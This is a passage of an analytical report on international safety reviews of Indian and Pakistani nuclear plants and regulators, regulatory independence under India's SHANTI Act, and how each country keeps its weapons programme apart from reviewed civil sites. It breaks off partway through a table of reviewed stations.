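In the summer before the visit, workers at the site took in radioactive tritium in two incidents, 38 of them at unit 5 in June 2012 and four more at unit 4 in July. Unit 4 was one of the two reactors the IAEA was due to review.

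The team arrived on 29 October and stayed until the middle of November. Its members were IAEA staff and reviewers from Belgium, Canada, Finland, Germany, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden, and together they had about 350 years of nuclear experience. All eight countries belong to the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Canada and Romania run CANDU reactors, so their reviewers would have known the type well.

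In its published conclusions, the IAEA praised the station's safety culture, its system for managing training and its practice of rehearsing maintenance on mock-ups, which improves the work and reduces workers' radiation doses. Staff could easily look up accounts of past mishaps and used them. After Fukushima, the station had installed extra connections for pumping cooling water into the reactors in an emergency, and crews regularly practised using them.

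The team's most significant proposals covered five subjects:

- **Fire doors.** The station needed a better programme of inspection and maintenance to find and correct defects that could stop the doors from working.
- **Cables.** It should do more to keep electrical cables in good condition.
- **Surveillance tests.** These are the routine tests of equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong. The team wanted better functional checks, which show whether the equipment does its job.
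- **Root-cause analysis.** The station should investigate mishaps more thoroughly, so that it learned everything they had to teach.
- **The site emergency control centre.** People had to be able to stay in it after an accident and to monitor radiation outside continuously.

After the 1993 fire at Narora, NPCIL improved fire detection and separated cables at its stations. Nearly twenty years later, international reviewers still found weaknesses in how one of its newer plants maintained its fire doors. The doors themselves may have been sound, but a fire door that someone has wedged open or that no longer latches gives little protection, and only regular inspection will catch such problems.

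The team praised the station's use of past mishaps, and staff could easily find the reports on them, but the proposal on root causes implies that some of the analysis in those reports stopped too soon. If a worker takes in tritium, for example, an investigator can simply blame a missing mask or can also ask why the job began without one. None of the five main proposals dealt with radiation protection, even though the team reviewed that subject a few months after the exposures.

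The emergency centre was probably the most expensive of the five items, but the press release issued by the IAEA (2012) at the end of the visit mentioned only the other four as examples of the team's advice. The release also listed the station's programme of educating local people about radiation among the good practices. The proposal for the centre appears in the published conclusions, but most journalists would have seen only the press release.

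The station's managers told the team they were determined to address its findings and asked for a follow-up visit, which took place in February 2014. The IAEA team had asked for an emergency centre in which people could stay after an accident. After Fukushima, AERB required every site to build a support centre, in addition to its existing control centre, that could withstand floods, cyclones and earthquakes and remain usable after a severe accident. In August 2022, almost ten years after the IAEA team's request, the Government of India reported that these centres were under construction at five sites, including Rajasthan.

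India completed the cheaper work faster. By 2022 every operating Indian station had solar-backed emergency lighting, revised emergency procedures and the extra water connections that the IAEA team had praised at Rajasthan. Stations that needed them also had additional backup generators on higher ground. These measures came out of India's own reviews after Fukushima, so the IAEA deserves only a little of the credit.

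An OSART mission examines one plant, and the operator has to apply the lessons at its other plants. An incident at Narora in April 2020 suggests how hard that is. The reactor lost its normal power supply, and a diesel generator meant to power one of two safety circuits tripped. The other circuit had power, so the reactor was never without backup. Investigators partly blamed poor preventive maintenance of the generator's circuit breaker. The IAEA had asked for better checks on standby equipment at Rajasthan eight years earlier. A better functional test might have caught the faulty breaker at Narora, but the published account is too short to confirm this.

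### Should the team have gone to Tarapur?

A. Gopalakrishnan, a nuclear engineer who headed AERB in the mid-1990s, criticised the government's choice of plant for the IAEA review. He argued that foreign experts should have reviewed Tarapur 1 and 2, India's oldest reactors. Both are boiling water reactors that General Electric built in the 1960s, and the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi was also a General Electric boiling water reactor. Tarapur was therefore the obvious plant to review if India was inviting the IAEA because of Fukushima.

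The plant's age strengthens his case, because the government could have expected harsher criticism of an older plant. Even within the Rajasthan site, the government chose a newer pair of reactors. Rajasthan 2 is about 19 years older than Rajasthan 3, according to a list of reactor ages from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office. From 2019 to 2021, the workforce at India's old heavy-water reactors received about twice as much radiation per reactor as the workforce at the newer ones.

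There is still a reasonable case for choosing Rajasthan 3 and 4. Most Indian reactors are heavy-water reactors of about the same size and design, so NPCIL could apply advice on this pair at its other heavy-water stations, whereas advice on Tarapur's equipment would have helped only Tarapur. The government could also point to its work at Tarapur, where it had inspected and upgraded the two reactors over the years and later fitted them with a filtered vent, which lets operators release pressure from the containment while trapping much of the radioactive material. The heavy-water stations that needed such vents were still waiting for them in 2022.

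On 8 January 2020 NPCIL shut down Tarapur unit 1 to refuel it, and during a scheduled inspection staff found water seeping through a weld in the main cooling pipework. The cause was stress corrosion, which slowly cracks steel under tension in hot water. Staff then found similar defects in other welds at both units. On 17 January leaking hydrogen burned in the basement of the plant's ventilation stack, after corrosion had damaged a waste-gas pipe.

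The inspection programme worked in the case of the seepage, though rather late. The hydrogen fire reflects worse on NPCIL, which introduced regular inspections of the gas pipe only after the fire. An experienced maintenance reviewer from another boiling water reactor might well notice a missing inspection, and Finland, Germany and Sweden, which all sent people to Rajasthan, had reactors of that type. WANO had reviewed Tarapur too, but neither WANO nor NPCIL publishes whether its team asked about the gas pipe.

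Both reactors were still shut in August 2022, while NPCIL considered how to repair or replace the pipes. They returned to service in June 2026 after extensive refurbishment, according to World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026). Gopalakrishnan's argument applies at least as well now as it did in 2012, because the reactors are more than 56 years old and NPCIL plainly intends to keep using them.

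### Questions from other governments

India also undergoes a milder form of review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which involves no plant visits. Members submit national reports every few years and answer written questions about them. A group of countries then discusses each report in Vienna and lists challenges for the government to work on. The process is more public than WANO's because AERB publishes India's reports and many of its answers on its website.

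In 2015 and 2016, pressure tubes leaked in both of the older reactors at Kakrapar. NPCIL was already using a tool to measure the tubes' diameter and wall thickness and to check for flaws. After the leaks, it found small spots of corrosion on the outside of tubes and added inspections for them. A visiting WANO team would probably have missed the corrosion, since peer reviewers mostly watch how people work and nobody at the plant was looking for it.

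At the next review meeting, the other governments challenged India to find the root cause of the leaks, finish its post-Fukushima improvements, and prepare for a rapid expansion of nuclear power. By the following review, India had satisfied them on all three, according to the *Country Review Report for India* by the Country Group, the countries assigned to examine India. The group also commended AERB for increasing its presence at the power stations.

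Foreign governments can also ask questions in writing. One asked why people near certain Indian stations received higher radiation doses than people near others. AERB acknowledged the difference and explained that the oldest heavy-water reactors, at Rajasthan and Madras, have an air-filled space around the reactor vessel, where radiation turns some of the argon in the air into a radioactive form. Later designs fill this space with water. AERB added that the doses were far below the annual limit.

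Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan presided over the latest meeting, in April 2026, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). The head of AERB led India's 15-member delegation, which included staff from NPCIL and from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), a state laboratory that also works on nuclear weapons. AERB's press release, *India Participates in the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), described the talks as constructive but gave no findings about India.

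### Foreign regulators examine AERB

AERB hosted an IRRS mission on its regulation of power plants from 16 to 27 March 2015. The reviewers made 13 recommendations and 21 suggestions, and AERB published their report. One early concern was that AERB would have to supervise new construction without neglecting the reactors already running, because India expected to generate much more nuclear power within a decade, according to Stainless Steel World's *IAEA reviews India's nuclear regulatory framework*.

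The team also told the Indian government to put AERB's independence into law. AERB could do little about this itself. The government had created it in 1983 by an official notification rather than by an act of Parliament, and had delegated to it certain powers under the Atomic Energy Act of 1962. The government could in principle have changed those powers with another notification.

AERB and NPCIL, the company it regulated, both answered to the people responsible for building more reactors. AERB reported each year to the Atomic Energy Commission, which sets nuclear policy, and sent its budget proposals through it. The commission's chairman also heads the Department of Atomic Energy, which controls NPCIL. NPCIL follows guidelines from the same commission, as the Indian parliamentary Committee on Public Undertakings' *Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL)* (2025) notes. AERB also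 got much of its safety research from BARC, which is part of the same department and whose facilities AERB does not regulate.

The government replies that AERB is independent in practice because it has no duty to promote nuclear power, it controls its own spending once Parliament has approved the money, and its chairman has the legal authority to enforce the safety rules. This argument has some merit, since a regulator with a weak legal position can still act firmly if its chairman is stubborn and the government leaves it alone. But its independence then depends on the chairman and the government of the day, and it would need that independence most when a reactor was behind schedule and ministers wanted it running.

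Singh's government introduced a bill for a new regulator in September 2011, as it had promised after Fukushima, but Parliament never passed it, and it lapsed in 2014. When the IRRS team visited in 2015, the legal position was the same as before the accident.

The foreign regulators visited again from 9 to 20 June 2022. AERB had hoped to receive them in January 2021, but the pandemic delayed the visit. The team, led by senior Canadian regulator Ramzi Jammal, also reviewed the radioactive sources that Indian hospitals, factories, farms and laboratories use. The Lokmat Times (2022) reported that the team thought AERB could improve its supervision of these sources.

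The result for power plants was much better. The team closed 11 of the 13 recommendations and 20 of the 21 suggestions from 2015, and it made no new findings on the subjects of the first visit. Since that visit, AERB had reorganised its staff, adopted a new management system, strengthened its inspections and improved its emergency preparations. It had also stationed observers at the power plants, and they reported to it daily.

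These are good figures, but a small change in procedure counts the same in them as a change in the law. Although AERB could carry out most of the advice on its own authority, only Parliament could make the regulator independent in law, and it had not done so by June 2022. The recommendation on independence was presumably one of the two still open.

### The SHANTI Act

In December 2025, Parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and the nuclear liability law of 2010. The act gives AERB statutory recognition, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). For 42 years, AERB's legal basis had been a notification alone. A government that wanted to abolish it would now have to go to Parliament.

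That meets part of what the foreign regulators asked for in 2015. They also wanted AERB separated from bodies with an interest in its decisions, and naming the regulator in a statute does not by itself achieve this. AERB's independence depends on who appoints and can dismiss its members, where its money comes from and who writes its rules. There was some evidence about the rules on 14 August 2026, when the Department of Atomic Energy, which controls NPCIL, published the draft rules and regulations under the Act. The public had three weeks to comment on them.

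The Act makes AERB's independence more important because it lets private companies take a limited part in running nuclear power plants, which only the central government and its companies could do under the old law. AERB will have to regulate these private companies alongside their competitor, NPCIL, while the department that controls NPCIL keeps a role in making the rules. A private operator that loses a dispute with AERB might reasonably ask whether AERB would have treated NPCIL the same way.

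No such dispute had arisen by the summer. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only once the rules were in force, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). Meanwhile AERB continued its ordinary work, clearing NPCIL in November to start Rajasthan 8.

The draft rules would also bar India from licensing a foreign reactor design unless the regulator in its country of origin had approved it and a reactor of that design was already running somewhere. This would spare AERB some of the work of assessing unfamiliar designs and keep out untested ones, but it would also make AERB partly dependent on how well another country's regulator had done its job.

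AERB will need the help because the government wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than eleven times what NPCIL had in 2025. When the foreign regulators warned in 2015 that supervision would have to keep pace with expansion, they had a much smaller expansion in mind.

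## What have international reviewers examined and found in Pakistan?

Pakistan had hosted six OSART missions by May 2022, while India has hosted one. Pakistan's government has also published short accounts of several WANO reviews, including their criticisms, whereas NPCIL does not publish WANO's findings. Outsiders can therefore see which faults later teams found again at a Pakistani plant.

### The old reactor at Karachi

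Three of Pakistan's six OSART missions went to Chashma, in 1996, 2004 and 2015. Karachi had the country's only working power reactor until 2000, so at least some of the other three probably went there.

An IAEA Assessment of Safety Significant Events Team (ASSET) visited the Karachi plant in 1989, after its refuelling machine locked. The machine clamps on to a pressure tube while the reactor is running, so it is a safety problem if it fails to release. The IAEA had started the ASSET service in 1986 to draw lessons from individual mishaps and share them with other plants. *IAEA ASSET service* (Abdul Ghafoor, 1996) credits the visit with many actions that made the plant safer. The paper gives the plant's perspective and the IAEA published it, so its account is probably somewhat favourable.

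In August 1999 IAEA experts reviewed the Karachi plant's probabilistic safety study, which estimates how likely combinations of failures are to damage the reactor core. In November another team reviewed how the plant managed ageing equipment and raised 17 issues. By the time the IAEA returned in February 2007, the plant had resolved five of them, partly resolved ten, and was still working on two. The team rewrote the advice that had not been fully carried out and added 22 recommendations on particular components and structures. It took into account that Karachi had run for almost 15 years cut off from its original suppliers while safety standards rose elsewhere.

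In November 2000, the IAEA sent experts to Karachi to advise on ageing instrument cables, whose insulation becomes brittle after years of heat and radiation. Almost 18 years later, in October 2018, another IAEA team found that the plant still had no systematic programme for managing cable ageing. The team listed nine weaknesses, including this one and an inadequate programme for proving that safety equipment would work under accident conditions.

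The 2018 team arrived on 1 October, the day after the plant's permission to operate ran out. It did not check whether the 2007 advice had been followed, and it deliberately ignored how much longer PAEC planned to run the reactor. PAEC restarted the reactor in 2019 and closed it permanently in August 2021, so some of the nine weaknesses mattered less than they might seem to.

### Chashma in 1996 and 2004

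The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* dates the first Chashma mission to October 1996, three and a half years before the reactor first started up. Taylor's *Operational Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) lists project management, civil engineering, equipment installation and quality assurance among the areas teams examined on such early visits. The IAEA's *OSART Programme Highlights 1995-1996* (1998) summarises eight missions from those two years, but not the one to Chashma.

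The next team came in January 2004, when the 300-megawatt reactor had been supplying electricity for three and a half years. Most of the reviewers were European.

The IAEA published the team's main conclusions. The team found the engineers and managers well educated, devoted to the company and open about their problems. It also found that the plant trained its control room staff well and had a good training centre. The team said that making full use of the centre would bring great benefits, which suggests that PAEC was not doing so.

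Most of the criticism concerned management. The team told managers to delegate more, coach their staff and think further ahead, with a strategic plan that each department would turn into its own plan of action. It also called for stronger technical support for the reactor's operators, a working system for learning from mishaps, and faster writing and revision of procedures in most areas. Without up-to-date procedures, staff have to work from memory, which is risky at a plant that has been running for less than four years.

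The team assessed safety culture separately. At the end of the visit, each member filled in a questionnaire ranking the plant's main strengths and weaknesses. They agreed on a list of areas for improvement that included "the acceptance of low standards and practices". Staff needed to follow procedures and radiation protection rules more closely, and managers needed to spend more time in the plant and insist on high standards. The team also wanted PAEC to set up a safety committee at head office.

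The list also included management's own commitment to safety culture, although the same team praised the managers' enthusiasm for improving safety. The two judgements are compatible, because a manager can sincerely want a safer plant and still fail to correct a worker who is breaking the rules.

The team also wrote that Chashma had difficulty "due to isolation from the rest of the nuclear industry". Six years earlier, the IAEA had observed in its *Highlights* that isolation was disappearing, even in countries with young nuclear programmes, but Chashma was evidently an exception. The export embargo kept Western suppliers away. Chashma's designers had modelled it on Qinshan 1 in China, the only other reactor of its kind then running, so engineers at Chashma had one sister plant to consult, while engineers at a French reactor had dozens. PAEC's contacts with other CANDU operators were of limited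 use at a pressurised water reactor.

An IAEA team returned for a follow-up in January 2006, and other experts reviewed Chashma's design safety documents later that month. The calendar links to the conclusions of the 2004 mission but not to a report on either 2006 visit, so it is hard to say how much the plant had fixed by then.

### Chashma in 2015 and 2017

The next OSART mission to Chashma 1 ran from 23 November to 10 December 2015. Its reviewers came from Brazil, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, along with IAEA staff. None of these countries had supplied a reviewer in 2004. Any weakness that both teams found is therefore unlikely to reflect only how one reviewer's country runs its reactors.

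The reactor was not running for at least part of the visit. PAEC had shut it down on 11 September to refuel it and then found cracks at the roots of the turbine blades, according to the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *Seventh National Report for 2017 Review Meeting* (2016). PNRA did its own investigation of the turbine and allowed a restart only in December. Reviewers who visit during a long shutdown see plenty of maintenance but less of how the control room crew handles a reactor at power.

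The IAEA praised a decontamination facility for injured workers that was staffed around the clock and a shift schedule that gave operators enough time for training. Instructors also reviewed the daily operating logs for the refresher course and replayed real events on the simulator.

Its most significant proposals covered three subjects:

- **Managers' expectations.** Managers should tell staff clearly what they expected, and challenge and correct unsafe behaviour.
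- **Emergency diesel generators.** The plant should monitor and analyse more systematically how reliable and available they were.
- **Procedures.** The plant should improve the way it reviewed and validated them, so that operators always had valid documents.

The plant's procedures probably improved between 2004 and 2015. The 2004 team wanted the plant to write and revise them faster in most areas, while the 2015 team was mainly concerned with checking existing ones. The advice to managers changed much less. Both teams wanted them to stop tolerating poor practice, though the 2015 wording was milder.

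A follow-up team visited the plant from 11 to 15 December 2017. It concluded that Chashma had dealt with, or was dealing with, 97 per cent of the recommendations, according to the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *National Report for Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2022). That share is about average for OSART follow-ups worldwide.

The team judged that the plant had made insufficient progress on one issue, its programme for learning from operating experience. The IAEA's *Highlights* defines this grade to mean that nothing the plant has done or plans to do makes a solution likely within a reasonable time. The 2004 team had asked for an effective programme of this kind almost 14 years earlier.

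Chashma then changed its corrective action programme, the system through which a plant records faults, decides on their causes and assigns someone to fix them. A group from several departments now met daily to sort new reports, as did a committee that approved causes and remedies. Daily meetings should prevent reports from piling up, but they do not by themselves ensure that staff investigate causes more thoroughly.

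### What Pakistan disclosed about WANO's reviews

A WANO member may disclose what reviewers said about its own plants. In 2017 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety listed international peer reviews among the issues many of them shared. PNRA addressed this issue in its 2022 national report, written with PAEC, and described WANO's findings at some length. Pakistan summarized the findings itself and chose what to include.

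WANO reviewed the old Karachi reactor from 4 to 21 December 2017, overlapping for five days with another international team's work in Pakistan. PAEC had expected this review a year earlier. The reviewers noted three strengths. The station had built a computer system that displayed and recorded control data in real time. It had improved contamination control with a single entrance to the most contaminated zone, separate tools and differently coloured protective clothing. It had also protected the trays in the cable gallery so that one fire could not disable safety systems meant to be independent of one another.

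In a few instances, the reviewers saw staff depart from important steps of the procedure for testing the emergency diesel generators. They also found gaps in how staff protected equipment from damage or error during operation and maintenance. Equipment faults had persisted for years because the station's systems for planning work and for analysing and correcting problems had often failed to deal with them. The reviewers warned that this could leave the plant vulnerable to further significant events. They also found that the station's leaders had not set and enforced high enough standards.

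The team also compared the station with ten traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture. Work processes had the most room for improvement, followed by the accountability of leaders. Continuous learning was the strongest trait, despite the criticism of long-standing faults. One possible explanation is that the staff were keen to learn, but the station was bad at turning what they knew into repairs. The IAEA team at Chashma had met similar staff in 2004.

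WANO reviewed unit 1 at Chashma in 2012 and unit 2 in April and May 2015. Faulty controllers on the feedwater pumps had tripped unit 2 three times in one fuel cycle before staff fixed them in June 2014. After the 2015 review, the plant set out to improve its root-cause analysis, radiation protection, chemistry monitoring and emergency facilities. A follow-up team in March 2017 found progress on every point satisfactory or on track.

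In March 2018 WANO spent five days reviewing organisation, human performance, operations and equipment reliability at unit 1. It recommended improvements to the corrective action programme, self-assessment and efforts to prevent human error. In August and September it reviewed all four Chashma units, focusing on configuration, meaning whether the plant's equipment matches its drawings and procedures. If someone changes a valve but not the drawing, the next person to isolate that pipe may close the wrong valve. When WANO returned in February 2021, it found progress satisfactory in most areas.

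WANO also reviewed PAEC's head office in May 2015 and returned in November. By then PAEC had strengthened head-office supervision of its power plants. After Fukushima it had sent teams of senior experts to assess each operating plant and report directly to its chairman. These steps moved PAEC at least closer to having the head-office safety committee that the 2004 OSART team had asked for.

Pre-startup reviews are harder to trace. Chashma 3 had one in January 2016, four months before PNRA let the operator load fuel, and PAEC planned one at Chashma 4 for January 2017. PNRA does not mention one for Karachi 2 or 3 in its 2022 account of peer reviews. The two 1,100-megawatt reactors began commercial operation in May 2021 and April 2022. WANO requires its members to host such reviews, so both reactors may well have had one.

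Other operators may not learn much from pre-startup reviews. According to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), the members' website carries results from only some of these reviews, and nobody has systematically collected the lessons for the industry.

### Foreign regulators examine PNRA

Pakistan first asked for an IRRS mission in November 2006, but the visit did not take place, for reasons the IAEA describes only as beyond PNRA's control. The government asked again in August 2011, and the team visited Islamabad from 28 April to 9 May 2014, a year before a similar team examined AERB in India.

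Liu Hua of China led the 17 reviewers, who came from 15 countries. China was building two reactors in Pakistan at the time, so it had a commercial interest in a regulator that licensed them smoothly. But the team also included two Americans, a Canadian and a German, which makes a lenient verdict less likely. The reviewers watched PNRA inspect a research reactor and a hospital, and observed its emergency centre during an exercise at Chashma.

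The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to Pakistan* (2014) described PNRA as independent and competent, with all the powers that IAEA standards require. A government ordinance had established PNRA in 2001 and separated it from PAEC, which promotes nuclear power. This gave PNRA a stronger legal position than India's AERB, which still had no basis in statute.

The team still made 13 recommendations and 31 suggestions, many of them on problems that PNRA had already found in its own assessment. Pakistani rules did not clearly assign the main responsibility for safety or specify who would pay for dismantling old reactors and managing their waste. Operators had no set procedure for appealing PNRA's decisions. The national emergency centre needed modernising, and PNRA's inspectors needed to focus more on what mattered most for safety.

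A team of seven foreign experts and a few IAEA staff returned to Pakistan for a follow-up review from 28 February to 7 March 2022. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Pakistan* (2022), the team closed all 13 recommendations and 29 of the 31 suggestions. Pakistan had modernised the emergency centre, issued national policies and many new regulations, and arranged to set money aside for waste and dismantling. The team thought PNRA had gained credibility by regulating the construction and start-up of three new power plants.

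India's regulator had 11 of 13 recommendations closed in the same year, but the two counts do not show that PNRA is the better regulator. In its reports on Pakistan, the IAEA warns against comparing such counts between countries. Work can also remain after a recommendation is closed. The 2022 team still found cases in which PNRA could better grade inspection findings by their importance for safety, and the 2014 team had given similar advice. The 2022 team also encouraged PNRA to involve the public more in its decisions, and the government to consider joining the international convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste.

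PNRA has shown some willingness to challenge PAEC. During a safety review of the Karachi reactor between 2013 and 2015, it sent 270 queries on 100 reports before it accepted the result. When the reactor's permission to operate expired in 2018, PNRA extended the licence only on the condition that the reactor stay shut. It allowed a restart in May 2019, after inspections of the fuel channels, pipes and steam generators.

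PNRA's workload has grown with Pakistan's nuclear capacity, which rose from 755 megawatts in mid-2015 to 2,612 in mid-2021. In 2021, PNRA concluded that it needed more technical specialists for its existing work. It had about 344 professionals in 2022. The 2014 review team had also named rapid growth as a major challenge.

Other governments evidently think well enough of PNRA to have unanimously elected its chairman, Faizan Mansoor, to preside over the 2026 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the September 2024 vote in *Pakistan's Election as Chair of Convention on Nuclear Security (CNS)* (2024), whose title misnames the convention. The ministry took the vote as recognition of an exemplary safety record. Such elections are partly diplomatic and involve no plant inspections, but this one suggests that the isolation of 2004 had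 eased, at least for the regulators.

### The same faults in later reviews

The weakness reviewers have found most often is in learning from mishaps. After WANO's 2012 review and its 2015 follow-up, Chashma 1 updated its programme for learning from its own experience, and PNRA reported in 2016 that the plant had established and implemented self-assessment. But in December 2017 the IAEA found insufficient progress on operating experience, and three months later WANO asked for better self-assessment. The plant probably did have a written programme in 2016 that staff had begun to use, but the reviewers wanted to see it change how the plant worked.

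Karachi's emergency diesel generators showed a similar pattern. WANO sent four missions to the station to give technical help rather than to review it. In 2016 PNRA reported better performance figures for the generators and said that a WANO team had seen staff following procedures more closely in 2014. In December 2017, however, WANO's reviewers saw staff departing from the procedure when testing the generators. The better figures and the 2017 finding could both be accurate, because a generator can start reliably even when staff skip a step in the test, but the skipped step might have revealed a fault.

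Reviewers also criticised managers for tolerating low standards at Chashma in 2004 and, more gently, in 2015, and found much the same at Karachi in 2017. Two organisations and several unrelated teams reached this conclusion, even though the two sites had different reactors and staff. Both sites answered to PAEC, so the cause may lie partly in how PAEC chose, trained and judged its managers.

There are reasons not to read too much into the repetition. Reviewers look for room to improve and nearly always find some, and WANO compares plants with the best ones, which keep improving. The complaints are also common elsewhere. The IAEA reported in the *Highlights* that managers in many countries spent too little time with their workers and that some plants made poor use of other plants' experience. The team that reviewed Rajasthan in 2012 also wanted deeper analysis of root causes. PAEC was also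 opening new reactors throughout this period, which must have spread its experienced staff thinly.

The reviews seem to have worked best where Pakistan could build, buy or write what the reviewers wanted. It modernised an emergency centre and issued regulations, and the plants improved their procedures. Working habits changed more slowly. A short follow-up visit is a weak test of whether they have changed, because a plant can show visitors a new committee much more easily than it can show them that a foreman now stops a job when something looks wrong.

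Pakistan has also begun to do some of these reviews itself. In March 2016 PAEC's head office examined the Karachi reactor against WANO's performance objectives. PNRA first assessed its own safety culture, then used an IAEA method to assess safety culture at Chashma 1 in 2019 and Karachi in 2020. Its staff drew on routine visits and the plants' reports of mishaps and near misses, which gave them far more material than a foreign team can gather in three weeks. They can also return at any time, but they lack foreign reviewers' experience of how other countries run their reactors.

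PNRA has somewhat overstated what international peer reviews found in Pakistan. It told other governments in 2016 and 2022 that the reviews had confirmed the excellent safety record of the country's plants. But OSART teams do not try to judge a plant's overall safety, as Taylor explains, and in the same 2022 report PNRA summarised WANO's warning about unresolved equipment faults at Karachi.

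## How were the weapons programmes kept out of the reviewers' sight?

Foreign reviewers have visited Chashma and Karachi many times. Pakistan does its weapons work at other sites, so it never had to steer the reviewers away from it. India, by contrast, has let foreign engineers review several power stations that it keeps closed to IAEA safeguards inspectors.

### Pakistan's separate sites

Pakistan has six power reactors with a combined capacity of 3,530 megawatts, all under item-specific safeguards. On 4 March 2026 the IAEA's governing board unanimously approved an agreement for a seventh, Chashma 5, which should start operating by 2030, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The ministry described the country's nuclear power operations as "fully safeguarded".

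Pakistan makes plutonium for weapons in heavy-water reactors at Khushab, in Punjab, which no safeguards agreement covers. OSART missions and WANO peer reviews do not go there either, because they are for power stations. South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine linked to the Stimson Center in Washington, puts Pakistan's unsafeguarded reactor capacity at 186 megawatts of heat, equivalent to about 62 megawatts of electricity. Each of the two newer power reactors at Karachi generates 1,100 megawatts of electricity.

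Pakistan could easily separate its civil and weapons programmes because it bought its power reactors abroad and the suppliers insisted on safeguards. It therefore never had to decide which of its power stations to open to inspection.

### India's separation plan

India built most of its reactors itself, and the Department of Atomic Energy ran both civilian and military work. In a July 2005 joint statement with the United States, India promised to separate the two, and its 2006 separation plan let India decide which facilities were civilian. India would offer a facility for safeguards only if this would not "impact adversely on India's national security", according to the plan, as quoted by South Asian Voices. India also told the IAEA that a reactor's connection to the electricity grid did not determine whether it was civilian, so a power station could supply households and still be left off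 the civilian list.

The safeguards agreement follows the same principle. According to the IAEA (2008), India asked for an "umbrella agreement". When India notifies the agency of a facility, that facility becomes subject to safeguards and is added to an attached list. The IAEA cannot add a facility on its own initiative. Its inspectors may examine anything the agreement covers, but the inspection clauses (IAEA, 2008) require the agency to keep visits to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff.

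India can also try to take a facility off the list. In December 2018 a member of parliament asked how the country could leave international safeguards in the national interest. The government replied in the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018) that the agreement had "adequate provisions" for ending safeguards at a facility.

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) lists 29 entries as of August 2020. Twenty were reactors, some still under construction, and nine were fuel plants and stores. Some sites are only partly listed. At Tarapur, India listed the two old American reactors, a spent fuel store and a nuclear material store, but not the two larger Indian reactors. At the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad, the entries for uranium oxide and ceramic fuel cover only the plants in "Block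 A".

Eight reactors that India counts as operating, with a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts, are missing from the 2020 list: Tarapur 3 and 4, Madras 1 and 2, and Kaiga 1 to 4. In an answer to Parliament, the government named the same eight and explained that they ran on Indian uranium, while the safeguarded reactors used imported fuel. Two reactors under construction at Kaiga were also missing from the list. India has also kept its 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor outside safeguards. It is at Kalpakkam, the site of the Madras station.

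### Why the unsafeguarded reactors matter

Any reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium. Specialists call the plutonium weapon-grade if the operators remove the fuel early and reactor-grade if they leave it in for the usual period.

India made its weapon-grade plutonium in two reactors at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) near Mumbai: CIRUS, which closed in 2010, and Dhruva, which started in 1985 and still runs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that India had produced about 730 kilograms, give or take 170, by the beginning of 2026 (cited in The Week, *How big is India's nuclear arsenal*, 2026). At four kilograms per warhead, this would be enough for 140 to 225 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists, which uses these figures, thinks India may have assembled as many as 190.

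The unsafeguarded power reactors have produced much more plutonium, though of lower quality. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that India has separated 9.9 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium from their spent fuel, plus or minus 5.3 tonnes. That is about 14 times its weapon-grade stock. The margin of error alone is several times that stock, which shows roughly how much outsiders have to guess when inspectors cannot count the fuel.

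The panel treats this plutonium as a strategic stockpile that India could use in other reactors to make more plutonium, not as material directly available for weapons. It thinks about two tonnes may already have gone into fuel for breeder reactors. By contrast, India has separated only about 0.4 tonnes from the spent fuel of its safeguarded heavy-water reactors, and that plutonium remains under safeguards.

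The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026. It runs on plutonium and converts uranium around its core into new plutonium, which can be weapon-grade. According to an article in South Asian Voices that sets out Pakistan's concerns, the reactor could make 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 35 warheads. At that rate, it would take a little over five years to match everything CIRUS and Dhruva have produced. The estimate is a worst case, because it assumes that the reactor runs well and that India puts the new plutonium into warheads instead of breeder fuel.

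Some Indian experts say that the Department of Atomic Energy kept the breeder outside safeguards to run the reactor as it liked and protect an Indian design. The article counters that India's additional protocol, a supplement to its safeguards agreement, already obliges the IAEA to protect commercial and technical secrets. It also quotes Anil Kakodkar, a former head of the department, as saying that the reactor had to stay outside safeguards to maintain India's "minimum credible deterrent". His explanation suggests that the motive was not purely commercial and that India wanted to keep a military option open, though it may not have used that option.

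The same article makes a weaker argument based on reactor capacity. Before the breeder started, India had 2,446 megawatts of unsafeguarded reactors and Pakistan had 62, a ratio of 39 to one. But a power reactor that keeps its fuel in for the normal period makes almost no weapon-grade plutonium, while Pakistan's Khushab reactors exist to make it. The article concedes that power reactors and military reactors produce weapons material at different rates. It argues more convincingly that only safeguards could verify how India uses its unsafeguarded reactors.

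Uranium supply also connects the two halves of the programme. Imported fuel for the safeguarded reactors leaves more Indian uranium for the other eight reactors and for Dhruva. India can keep all the imported uranium in civilian use and still have more uranium for military purposes than it would without the imports.

### Who has been inside which station

The table combines the IAEA's list with what India's government has reported about peer reviews. The safeguards column gives the dates on which the IAEA received India's notification under the 2009 agreement. Older agreements already covered some of the reactors India had bought abroad.

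| Reactors | IAEA safeguards | WANO review | OSART mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2 | Yes, October 2009 | Yes | No |
| Tarapur 3–4 | No | Yes | No |
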